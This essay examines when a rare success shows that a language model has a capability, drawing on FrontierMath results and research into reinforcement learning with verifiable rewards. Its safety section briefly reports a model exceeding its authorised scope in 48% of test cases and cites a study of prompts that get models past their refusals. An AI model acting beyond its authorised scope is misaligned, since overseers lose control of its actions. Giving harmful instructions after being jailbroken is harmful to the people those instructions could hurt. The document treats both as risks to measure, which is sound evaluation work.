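3. Whatever a model can produce by reasoning, it is able to do.

If they are all true, the model has the capability.

An impressive answer is sometimes wrong, in which case it doesn't show that the model has the capability. In an example from the GDELT Project's *AGI & LLM Reasoning*, a model received one frame from a Russian news programme and linked it to "Bolshaya igra", which it described as a Russian theory of a long struggle with the West. An AI researcher who saw the answer counted it among the "glimmers of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). On a second run, the model treated the phrase as the name of an organisation's website, and on a third it correctly identified a talk show on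 Channel One. In its first answer, the model had mistaken the programme's title for a piece of history.

A model can also reach a correct answer by doing an easier task than the tester intended. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each solved a different Tier 4 problem by Jay Pantone, a mathematician who works in analytic combinatorics, and GPT-5.2 Pro later solved both. Epoch AI reports that Pantone found the solutions valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. The solutions are good evidence that the models can find these numbers, but weaker evidence that they can do the theoretical work he wanted to test.

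The premise about luck is ambiguous, because a model can be lucky either in guessing the right number or in choosing a method that works and then deriving the answer step by step. The correct run in Naskręcki's test was almost certainly not a lucky guess, but it was the only one of the 11 that fully recognised the special class of objects central to the problem. If the premise excludes this second kind of luck too, no rare success can satisfy it, because something has to go unusually well for a model to do what it fails to do 99 times out of 100. The argument therefore needs to count only lucky guesses as luck, and it then depends mainly on the premise that a model is able to do whatever it can produce by reasoning.

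### Darts, mathematicians and random text

A novice who hits the bullseye with one dart hasn't shown an ability to hit bullseyes. A dart that lands at random in the scoring area hits the inner bullseye about 0.14% of the time, since the bullseye takes up that fraction of the area. A novice who hits it 1% of the time is evidently aiming with some effect. But the successful throw was probably no better than many that missed by a few centimetres, because the novice's darts scatter widely and one occasionally lands in the middle.

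Unlike a dart throw, reasoning has many steps that depend on each other. Chance alone would hardly ever produce twenty correct steps in a row, so a sound solution shows more skill than a bullseye does. But a solution can still depend partly on luck. If five methods look equally promising, only one works, and the model picks at random, it finds the right method by luck even if it carries out every later step skilfully.

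A low success rate can be compatible with having a capability. Suppose a mathematician working on problems of a certain kind finds a proof on 5% of days. Few people would deny that this mathematician can prove such theorems. If the days were independent, the chance of at least one proof in 60 days would be about 95%. A model with a 1% success probability needs about 300 independent runs for the same chance, so by this standard it also has the capability but is slower.

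*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", Buckner's term for scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Comparing a single run of a model with a mathematician's published paper would be an example, because the paper leaves out the mathematician's failed attempts. But a mathematician also remembers those failures and can usually tell when a proof is correct, whereas a model starts every run afresh, and in Naskręcki's test it expressed similar doubts about its right and wrong answers. Three hundred runs at a 1% pass rate would give about three correct solutions among about 297 wrong ones. Unless somebody can pick out the correct ones, that is much less useful than one proof that its author knows to be right.

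In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random, with equal chances for every token in its vocabulary. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text, including a proof of any theorem that has one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular 1,000-token proof is one in 10^5000. If "can produce" means only that the chance is above zero, UNIFORM can do almost everything, and the notion of a capability is useless.

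The words "by reasoning" exclude UNIFORM from the argument, since it doesn't reason. We also can't conclude much from the example about a success probability of 1%, which is about 10^4998 times UNIFORM's. The example does show that a model doesn't have a capability just because it could produce the right output. Harding and Sharadin think people find the inference from "did" to "can" so natural because "can" has a sense in which anything that has happened was possible. In that sense, the premise about ability is trivially true. But people who compare models want to know what a model will do when given a problem. In the sense of "can" that matters to them, the premise is false unless it includes a condition on how dependably the model succeeds.

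### Competence and performance

Failures can also mislead. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to machines a distinction that Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows how to conjugate the verb but has slipped, whereas a monolingual English speaker who fails to understand Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

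Psychologists tell these cases apart by removing the obstacle and testing again. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When researchers showed them puppet shows, which required no movement from the babies, they stared longer at objects that floated without support, which showed that they expected the objects to fall. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak English, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which confirmed that he lacked the underlying competence.

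A 1% success probability is compatible with either case. If most of the failed runs hit a token limit, and a higher limit raises the success probability to 60%, the model is like the babies. If the failed runs contain false lemmas, and the success probability stays at 1% whatever the prompt, tools or limits, the model is more like Nim. We can distinguish the two cases by reading the failed runs and changing the conditions, but not by counting successes.

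Some failures fit neither comparison well. The researcher who wrote one Tier 4 problem that was still unsolved in January 2026 told Epoch AI that models probably fail because they rely on something that looks true and never try to prove it. Trying to prove it, as his own research had forced him to do, might show them that the truth is less simple. A model with this habit may know all the mathematics that the solution requires. But deciding which assumptions need a proof is itself a large part of mathematical skill, so it would be odd to treat the habit as only an obstacle to performance.

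### Reliable success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin offer a definition of capability that testers can apply, starting from a simpler one that they believe most researchers already use. Under the simpler definition, a model can do a task if it does it reliably under at least one set of test conditions, which include the prompt, the sampling method and the other software around the model. A model that fails only because of a bad prompt can therefore still count as capable.

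They think the simpler definition is too generous, because reliable success can be a coincidence. Their example is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. Kevin may have memorised the labels of all the vases, or he may be sorting them by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the damaged ones. Either way, his perfect record doesn't show that he can detect forgeries.

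Harding and Sharadin therefore add the condition that the model must be "trying" to do the task. A model is trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They use the word without claiming that models have intentions. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some test conditions, it reliably succeeds on the problems where it is trying. They test for trying by changing the input. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model that answers 57 because the user told it to always output 57 will fail this test, even though 57 is the right sum.

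A test close to this one took place on FrontierMath. GPT-5.2 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by the topologist Joel Hass, who then suggested a harder version of it. GPT-5.2 Pro solved that too, according to Epoch AI. One variant is a small sample, but a model that had found the first answer by luck would very probably have failed on the second version.

The test is harder to apply to rare successes. It compares the model's output before and after a change to the problem, but a model that succeeds once in 100 runs will usually follow a correct answer with a wrong one even if nothing changes. Testers would have to compare success rates instead, which at 1% takes hundreds of runs on each version of the problem.

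Under this definition, a model with a success probability of 1% lacks the capability, at least under the conditions of the test, if it was trying in all 100 runs. If it wasn't, the conclusion can change. Suppose the model estimated the answer from small cases in 90 of the 99 failed runs, without attempting the full problem. Testers would discard those runs, which leaves one success in ten. Testers could abuse this rule by discarding every failure, so Harding and Sharadin require them to set the criterion for trying in advance. They also advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of problems.

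They consider a model reliable if it succeeds across a range of problems, which repeated runs on one problem don't measure. Model A from the first section always solves the same ten problems out of 100, and model B solves each of the 100 one time in ten. Neither is reliable on the benchmark as a whole. Model A may still have a narrower capability, if testers can describe what its ten problems have in common and use that to find new problems it will solve. Model B has no group of problems that it solves reliably under the conditions tested.

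The definition requires only that a model be reliable under some conditions, so it is unclear whether rare successes can count as a capability. If a model solves each problem in 1% of attempts, a program that runs it 500 times per problem and returns any answer a proof checker accepts will solve 99% of the problems. Harding and Sharadin count the sampling method among the conditions, which suggests that the model has the capability. But they also regard elaborate software that chains many model calls together as creating a new model. On that view, which seems better here, the capability belongs to the combination of the model and the checker.

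| Meaning of "can solve the problem" | What a success probability of 1% implies |
| --- | --- |
| A correct solution is possible | Yes, but the same is true of random text |
| The model has the competence | Unclear until testers know why the other 99 runs failed |
| The model reliably succeeds when it tries | No under these conditions, unless it was doing something else in most of the failed runs |
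| The model succeeds in most runs | No |

### Most runs or any run

The GDELT Project takes the strictest position. It recommends running each prompt three to five times in fresh sessions and crediting a model with a capability only if most runs succeed. For benchmarks, it recommends running each problem five times and failing the model if any run is wrong.

There is a good case for a rule of this kind. People who hear that a model can do a task will expect it to succeed when they ask, but a model with a 1% pass rate will almost always fail. The rule also protects against selective reporting, because people share a striking success and forget the failures around it. Adamczewski and Bloom make a similar complaint about recent AI solutions to open mathematical problems, which they say fall short of a systematic study of what AI can do. Their benchmark therefore gives every model the same problems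 and budget.

The cut-offs are arbitrary, though. A model with a 60% chance of success on each run has a 68% chance of getting most of five runs right and an 8% chance of getting all five right. It would usually earn credit for a capability under one of the GDELT Project's rules and nearly always fail under the other. A model with a 1% chance of success on each run has about a one in 100,000 chance of passing even the lenient rule, so it would almost always get the same result as a model that can never solve the problem.

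The talk show example doesn't support these cut-offs either. The reruns were useful there because they showed that the first answer was false. But a proof that experts have already checked is still correct even if the model fails in a hundred later runs.

The argument for counting any sound solution is that a theorem in research needs only one proof, and failed runs use up only time and money. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes an open research problem that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price first got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve. Epoch then repeated the test with its own software and found three other models "capable of solving the problem at least some of the time". The estimate in an earlier section that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach also counted a problem if any run had solved it.

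When a model's success probability is high, it is reasonable to say that the model has the capability but is not fully reliable. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 scored above 67% on competition problems that Epoch rates 6 or 7 for difficulty, and solved every one at least once in four runs. It attributed the remaining gap to reliability. A model with a two-thirds chance of success on each run will solve a problem within four runs about 99% of the time, so these results are what we would expect from a model that knows how to solve such problems but sometimes makes mistakes. A model that succeeds on only 1% of runs is very different, even if it is described in the same way.

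A better argument for counting rare successes is that they can show what a slightly stronger system will do routinely. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 on Tier 4 ten times, and it solved 38% of the problems at least once. GPT-5.4 Pro, the more powerful version, also scored 38% in its ordinary test, which amounts to about one run. The two models didn't solve exactly the same problems, since only GPT-5.4 solved Naskręcki's.

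One model's success can also lead people to discover that other models already had the ability. Zvi's August 2026 blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* notes that two other models, Sol and Fable, had since proved one of the ten results, the existence of nonsofic groups, in their ordinary chat interfaces. Neither model had a recorded success on the problem before then, perhaps because nobody had asked in the right way. The comparison isn't quite fair to Astra, because it helps to know which problems are ripe for solving and whether to look for a proof or a counterexample.

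The weak point of this position is cost, since unlimited runs would put almost anything within reach. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, ran GPT-6 Astra on ten problems in October 2026 for $36 in total. At $3.60 per problem, 300 runs on one problem would cost about $1,100, and a 1% chance of solving an important open problem is a bargain if a program can check the proofs. At $300 per problem, the budget in the benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, 300 runs would cost $90,000.

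### A million uses

The right threshold also depends on the consequences of a success or failure. Harding and Sharadin accept this for harmful capabilities, noting that people may be concerned if there is any situation in which a model produces something like hate speech.

Suppose a model gives usable instructions for a dangerous act in one out of every 10,000 conversations where someone asks for them. A tester who tries 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing no usable instructions, but over a million such conversations, the model will give them about 100 times. Even if the chance is one in a million per conversation, there is a 63% chance that the model gives them at least once in a million conversations. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a single success, by the rule of three described earlier. An attacker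 who can recognise a useful answer can also keep trying, and at a 1% chance per attempt will probably need fewer than 100 attempts.

This is why published safety results are hard to interpret without the number of runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards of the released product, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. That is a large improvement, but zero cases in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate of 3%, or 30,000 cases in a million similar situations. Zero in 3,000 runs would be compatible with a rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 cases in a million.

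Testing without safeguards makes sense in this setting. Harding and Sharadin point out that a perfect content filter would remove a harmful ability from the product but leave it in the model. Because filters can fail, a safety evaluator has to consider what both the product and the model can do.

In some safety tests, a model that tries and fails still shows the behaviour researchers are looking for. Harding and Sharadin quote a 2023 study in which Zou and colleagues tested prompts that get around a model's refusals. Zou's team counted a test as successful if the model made "a reasonable attempt" at the harmful request, since models differ in their ability to give, for instance, correct instructions for building a bomb.

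A paying user worries instead about failures. A success probability of 1% means 990,000 failures in a million uses, and even 99% means 10,000. If a correct answer gains the user V and a wrong one loses them L, using the model is worthwhile on average only when its success probability is above L/(V + L). This threshold is 50% when the gain and loss are equal. For a model with a 1% success probability to be worth using, the loss must be less than 1/99 of the gain. That is realistic for a proof that a computer can check in seconds, but not for a tax return. First Proof moved towards the user's view in its October 2026 test by introducing negative marks, which encourage a system to give no answer rather than a wrong one.

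A safety evaluator may therefore count a 1% success rate as a capability while a user of the same model counts it as a failure, and both can be right. But for both, a capability requires more than a nonzero chance of success. UNIFORM has some chance of writing out any dangerous recipe, but evaluators don't need to worry about it because that chance is negligible even over all the uses that will ever take place.

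### What earlier solutions predicted on Tier 4

If rare successes reflect real capability, they should predict later successes. FrontierMath's Tier 4 allows a rough test of this, because Epoch AI tracks which problems at least one model has solved.

In January 2026, before Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro, models had solved 13 of the 48 private problems at least once. Epoch reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 and 4 of the other 35.

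| Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run | Problems | Solved by GPT-5.2 Pro | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some model had solved the problem | 13 | 11 | 85% |
| No model had solved the problem | 35 | 4 | 11% |

If earlier success had nothing to do with later success, about four of GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 solutions would have been to the 13 problems that earlier models had solved. The chance of 11 or more, as actually happened, would have been about one in 260,000. Even a single earlier solution was therefore strong evidence that the next model would solve the problem. The lack of one was weaker evidence that it would fail, since GPT-5.2 Pro solved four problems in a single run that no earlier model had solved.

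The obvious explanation is that all models find roughly the same problems easy, so GPT-5.2 Pro and earlier models both solved the easiest ones. If the order of difficulty were exactly the same for every model, GPT-5.2 Pro would have solved all 13 and two more, which is close to what happened. Epoch's runs on Tiers 1–3 show the same pattern. When Epoch divided those runs into six groups, only 25 of the 165 solved problems were solved in just one group.

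This is a serious objection to treating the result as evidence about the earlier model, though not to using an earlier success as a forecast, because a success still marks a problem as one of the easier ones. The forecast would work just as well whether that model had solved the problem in 1% of runs or in 80%. Most of the 13 successes may not have been rare. The best earlier score was 19%, or nine problems in one run, so at least nine of the 13 had been part of a single model's ordinary performance. GPT-5.2 Pro must have solved at least two of the remaining four, which is encouraging but far too little to settle the question. Some earlier solutions also came from closely related models, including GPT-5.2 itself.

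A smaller comparison is more relevant because it tests the same model twice. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro from autumn 2025, one on the ChatGPT website and one through Epoch's own software. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight, so they must have had four in common. Through Epoch's software, the model solved four of the six problems that it solved on the website (67%) and two of the 42 that it missed there (5%). Solving a problem in one run was thus a good sign that the model would solve it in the other, even though it failed 87% of the benchmark each time. However, the 67% is based on only six problems, so its 95% interval runs from 22% to 96%, and the two runs used different tools.

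Faulty problems also distort the comparison, because they tend to end up in the never-solved group. Suppose all 19 of the Tier 4 problems that Epoch later corrected or removed were among the 35 that no model had solved, and that GPT-5.2 Pro had no chance on any of them. It would then have solved 4 of 16 sound problems, or 25%, instead of 11%. That is still far below 85%, and chance alone would produce a difference this large only about one time in 500. An earlier success therefore still predicts a later one, though less strongly than the uncorrected rates suggest.

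### From three solved problems to all of them

The number of Tier 4 problems that some model had solved at least once rose from three to all of them in 14 months. The first and last figures in the table come from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, and the others come from Epoch AI.

| Time | Problems ever solved | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
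| July 2025, at launch | 3 | 6% |
| Autumn 2025, before GPT-5 Pro's runs | 8 | 17% |
| Autumn 2025, after them | 9 | 19% |
| January 2026, before GPT-5.2 Pro's run | 13 | 27% |
| January 2026, after it | 17 | 35% |
| Early 2026, after GPT-5.4 | 20 | 42% |
| September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra | All | 100% |

Even the three solutions at launch relied on correct assumptions that the models hadn't properly justified. According to 量子位, Epoch AI's website warned at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Earlier models' lack of success turned out to be a very poor predictor of what later models would do.

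The steep rise at the end is partly an effect of the corrections. After GPT-5.4, 28 of the 48 problems were still unsolved, but up to 19 of those may have been faulty. If all 19 were, models had already solved 20 of the 29 sound problems, or 69%, and only nine were left. Test conditions also changed. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised its token limit tenfold because models kept reaching the old one, and some of the record-setting tests took place on the ChatGPT website instead of in Epoch's own software. More runs can also raise the count of problems ever solved but can't lower it. One of the solutions that brought the total to 20 came from the ten extra runs of GPT-5.4.

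The count combines results from all models, so it can reach 100% before any single model does. This also happened in First Proof's October test, where the systems together solved all ten problems but the best system solved nine. In its run on the corrected version of Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%), even though it had supplied the first solution to the last unsolved problem.

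Jay Pantone wrote that last problem. Models had solved his other problems with numerical shortcuts, but 量子位 reports that he found the model's solution to this one fairly close to his own. That makes it better evidence of mathematical ability than the earlier answers, but one solution doesn't show how often GPT-6 Astra would find it again.

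## Rare successes and what reinforcement learning adds

A correct answer that turns up once in a hundred runs can be used to train the model. Developers let a model try a problem many times, have a program mark the answers, and adjust the model so that it produces runs like the correct ones more often. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), was used to train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. It raises pass rates a great deal, but researchers disagree about whether it enables a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally.

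### How training uses a batch of runs

The most common form of RLVR is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It repeats these steps over thousands of training problems:

1. The model makes a batch of runs, often 8 or 16, on one problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives the run a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Each run gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the batch's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards in the batch.
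4. The software changes the model so that the tokens in runs with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in runs with a negative advantage less likely.

If one run in a batch of 16 is correct, the average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the correct run has an advantage of +3.9 and each failed run has −0.26. With eight correct runs, the advantages are +1 for each correct run and −1 for each failed run. Training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one, provided the batch contains a success.

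If all 16 runs fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a zero-advantage group. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each run, all 16 runs fail about 85% of the time (0.99^16). At 0.1%, they all fail 98% of the time, and at 10%, only 19%. The model also learns nothing from a problem it solves in every run.

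Developers can return to the problem later. Over ten passes through the training set, a model with a 1% chance of solving it on each run has an 80% chance of at least one success, even if nothing it learns from other problems helps. At 0.01%, the chance is 1.6%. Larger batches also help. With 500 runs per batch, a problem with a 1% success rate would give no signal less than 1% of the time. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a method called BroRL that uses larger batches.

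Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, reword each problem three times and pool the runs on all four versions. A model that fails one wording may succeed on another. This cut the share of problems that gave no training signal by 18.6% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 13.8% for one with 4 billion. Part of that reduction must come from pooling 32 runs instead of 8. If each run has a 1% chance of success, the larger pool lowers the share of batches without a success from 92% to 72%.

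Training on one correct solution to a problem can also make another correct solution less likely. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method in 45% of its runs and by an unusual one in 5%. A batch of 16 runs contains about seven examples of the common method on average, and 44% of batches contain none of the unusual one. Training on those batches makes the common method more likely, and since probabilities add up to 1, the unusual one can become less likely. In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by giving correct runs smaller rewards when the batch contains many of them, and by relying mainly on penalties for wrong runs.

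### Pass@k before and after training

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion on six benchmarks, ranging from grade-school problems to the AIME. They ran each model 128 times per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 times on the hardest. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

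The trained models scored higher at k = 1, often by a wide margin. But the untrained "base" models improved more with extra runs and caught up with or overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of runs. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

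In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves with GRPO and tested it during training. The table shows its scores on 821 competition problems that they kept out of the training data.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 barely fell. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by three points but lowered pass@256 by more than four. Training raised the success probability on many problems towards 100%, but it also increased the number of problems that the model never solved.

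Yue and colleagues conclude from these results that RLVR mostly increases the frequency of solutions the base model could already produce. As further evidence, they found that the base model could predict the trained model's solutions, token by token, about as well as its own more typical solutions, though they tested this on only two problems. They also tested a model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. It beat its base model at every k, so the benchmark did leave room for scores above the base model's.

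Their own data don't support their claim that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model with six different algorithms, and on MATH500 all six versions scored between 96.4% and 97.4% at k = 256, compared with 96.2% for the base model. On the 821 problems in the table, three of the six also finished slightly ahead of the base model. These differences are small, so it would be fairer to call the results a tie.

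Later work with newer models also found a near tie at large k. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, made 512 runs on each of 120 AIME problems with Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO. Training raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%. The trained model still led by 57.1% to 52.5% at k = 128, but the base model led by 61.6% to 61.4% at k = 256, a difference of less than one problem. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the base led by 1.5 points at k = 256, or about two problems. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring statistical evidence both that the trained model is better at some smaller k and that it is worse at some larger k. A lead of two problems is unlikely to meet that standard.

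Even a tie supports much of the conclusion, because a model that had learned to solve many new problems should stay ahead. Successes that appear new after training can already be common in the base model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong at temperature zero before RLVR and right afterward. With 64 runs per problem, the base model solved all 29. Its average success probability on them was 23.5%, so most of these successes weren't rare.

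### How a model can lose a correct solution

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) shows mathematically how rewarding correct answers can make some problems harder for a model to solve when it uses the same few strategies for all problems.

Suppose 80 of 100 problems can be solved only with algebra and the other 20 only with geometry, and the right method works half the time. A model that tries algebra on 90% of its runs and geometry on the rest, whatever the problem, has a pass rate of 37% and a pass@100 of 99.9%. Reinforcement learning rewards algebra more often because it solves more of the problems. If training continues until the model tries algebra on 99.9% of its runs, the pass rate rises to 40%, but pass@100 falls to 81% because the model rarely tries geometry. The base model has the higher pass@k from k = 4 onward.

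Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 lowers the probability of success on at least one problem. If the hardest problems depend on strategies that are less successful than average, the base model's pass@k must overtake the trained model's at some k.

Liu's summary that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" goes further than the proof. The proof assumes that a model can't choose its strategy to suit the problem and never gets better at carrying out a strategy, but a real model can learn to do both. In the example, a model that learned to recognise geometry problems would reach a pass rate of 50% without any loss in pass@k at high k. Liu also proves that this loss doesn't occur when the model can adjust its strategy for each problem separately.

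Actual training runs do lose solutions. *ROSS* (2026) follows one problem about functional equations, with eight attempts at each of five points during training. The model solved it 1, 3, 2, 0 and 0 times. If the chance of success had stayed constant, all six successes would have fallen at the first three points only about 4% of the time. But one problem chosen as an example is weak evidence. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends counting the problems that the base model solved and the trained model lost, since pass@1 can hide these losses. Its method aims to preserve the model's ability to solve such problems during training, and most of the method's advantage came from avoiding these losses. The tests covered one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

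### Right answers from wrong reasoning

At k = 1,024, lucky guesses matter a great deal on the AIME. A program that guessed blindly would solve about 19 of 30 problems on average, as many as Yue and colleagues' trained model did. Base models may also benefit more from luck than trained ones because their answers vary more. In 16 runs on a problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers, while their trained model gave 8.0.

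Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. This measure is stricter than pass@k because it requires accurate and complete reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT) as well as a correct answer.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR, using up to 1,024 runs per problem. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The 2025 result is more convincing because the contest took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

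Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 10% of its runs, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. The average advantage is then about +1.9 for sound runs and −0.2 for flawed ones, so training makes sound reasoning more likely. But half of all correct answers in this example come from flawed runs, and they get the same reward as correct answers from sound runs. This may be why, when Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to answer many easier problems correctly almost every time while much of its reasoning on them still contained errors.

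Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing, so they read solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its runs. For 24 of 25 such grade-school problems, the base model had produced at least one sound solution. For the AIME, they removed the 12 of 30 problems they considered too easy to guess, and the curves for the other 18 followed a similar pattern. The base model had also produced a sound solution to five of the six AIME problems that it rarely solved and whose solutions they could judge. The curves also crossed in programming, where a guess would hardly ever pass all the unit tests.

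The two sets of results are compatible. Lucky answers probably account for part of the base model's recovery on the AIME, but they can't explain the programming results. The trained model also showed no improvement on Minerva when Wen and colleagues checked the reasoning. They suggest that training only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers didn't carry over to Minerva's physics problems and less restricted answer formats. Their reasoning checks also depend on the 8-billion-parameter judge, which they verified by hand only on selected cases. If the judge marks terse but valid solutions as incomplete, it will penalise the base model more, since training tends to make solutions longer.

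### Longer and staged training

Most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for a limited time on a narrow range of problems. ProRL, a 2025 method from Liu, Diao and colleagues, trains for thousands of steps on varied tasks and periodically resets the reference model, which limits how far the trained model can drift from it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL kept expanding the set of problems the model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar kinds of task, while progress levelled off on others.

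The 450-step experiment, where pass@256 fell during training, is only a partial reply, because it was much shorter and used one kind of problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical experience with such training, describes a team that cancelled a long training run after a similar comparison. With 64 runs per problem, the base model had solved 20 of 30 problems. The trained model had solved 19, none of them among the ten that the base model had missed. The report acknowledges that this didn't test ProRL's recipe. A near-tie after ordinary training is weak evidence about what a different and much longer method would do.

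Cai and colleagues try to teach a model to solve problems that give ordinary RLVR no signal. They first run the model up to 256 times on each training problem and sort the problems by how many runs it takes to get a correct answer. They then pick ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 runs and ten that it didn't solve at all, have a stronger model write solutions, and train the original model on those solutions. Next, they apply ordinary GRPO to a range of problems chosen to include hard ones but still produce some successes. They repeat the cycle three times.

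Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 on MATH500 and two years of the AIME by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Cai and colleagues report 538 cases in which a base model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of them. The base models would have solved some of these on a retest, as with the false gains described earlier. But chance would also make some solved problems go unsolved, and only 38 did, so most of the change must be real.

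The gain may not all be new reasoning, however. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 0% at k = 1 on both years of the AIME, and 23% and 12% at k = 256. Zhang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored about 20% at k = 1 on four years of the same contest and 68% at k = 256. The DeepSeek model in the study also scored 0% at k = 1 on the 2024 AIME, although Wen and colleagues relied on the same model to judge AIME solutions. Cai and colleagues' settings probably cut solutions off or missed correct answers. If so, the training may partly have taught the models to finish in time and in the expected form. The reported problem counts also don't match the percentages. For one Qwen model, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems before training, not the 86 reported.

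The method also doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone, since a stronger model supplies some solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model expands what a weaker one can solve. Cai and colleagues add that a few dozen well-chosen solutions may be enough to do this.

*AuXSpec* (2026) provides a cleaner counterexample. It trains a model with 27 billion parameters to write program specifications, which are formal statements of what a program must do. The researchers trained the model first on examples and then with reinforcement learning, and compared the versions before and after reinforcement learning on 300 problems. Within 256 runs per problem, both versions solved 256 problems, only the later version solved another 33, only the earlier one solved 1, and neither solved the remaining 10. The later version's lead in pass@k shrank from 13 points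 at k = 128 to just under 11 at k = 256, so the earlier version was catching up but still well behind.

By contrast, *PRISM* (2026) concludes too much from a similar result. It reports that an 8-billion-parameter model learned to solve programming problems it had failed in all 16 runs, and takes this as evidence of new problem-solving strategies. Sixteen failures are compatible with a success probability of up to 17%, so the model may already have been able to solve many of those problems some of the time.

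### When zero successes don't mean zero probability

Brown and colleagues argued that every correct solution has some chance of appearing. If so, no training method could add a new solution, and there would be nothing to dispute. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore compares how many problems each model solves in a large but limited number of runs. Its method, MaxRL, puts more weight on hard problems than GRPO does. On the 2025 AIME, the MaxRL model solved every problem that either the base model or the GRPO model solved, plus three that neither did. This is encouraging, but with only 30 problems, it could partly be luck.

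Brown and colleagues' argument doesn't hold when the software discards unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and *AuXSpec* all ran their tests with top-p set to 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Training can then make an impossible solution possible by making a discarded token slightly more likely, even though the model has barely changed.

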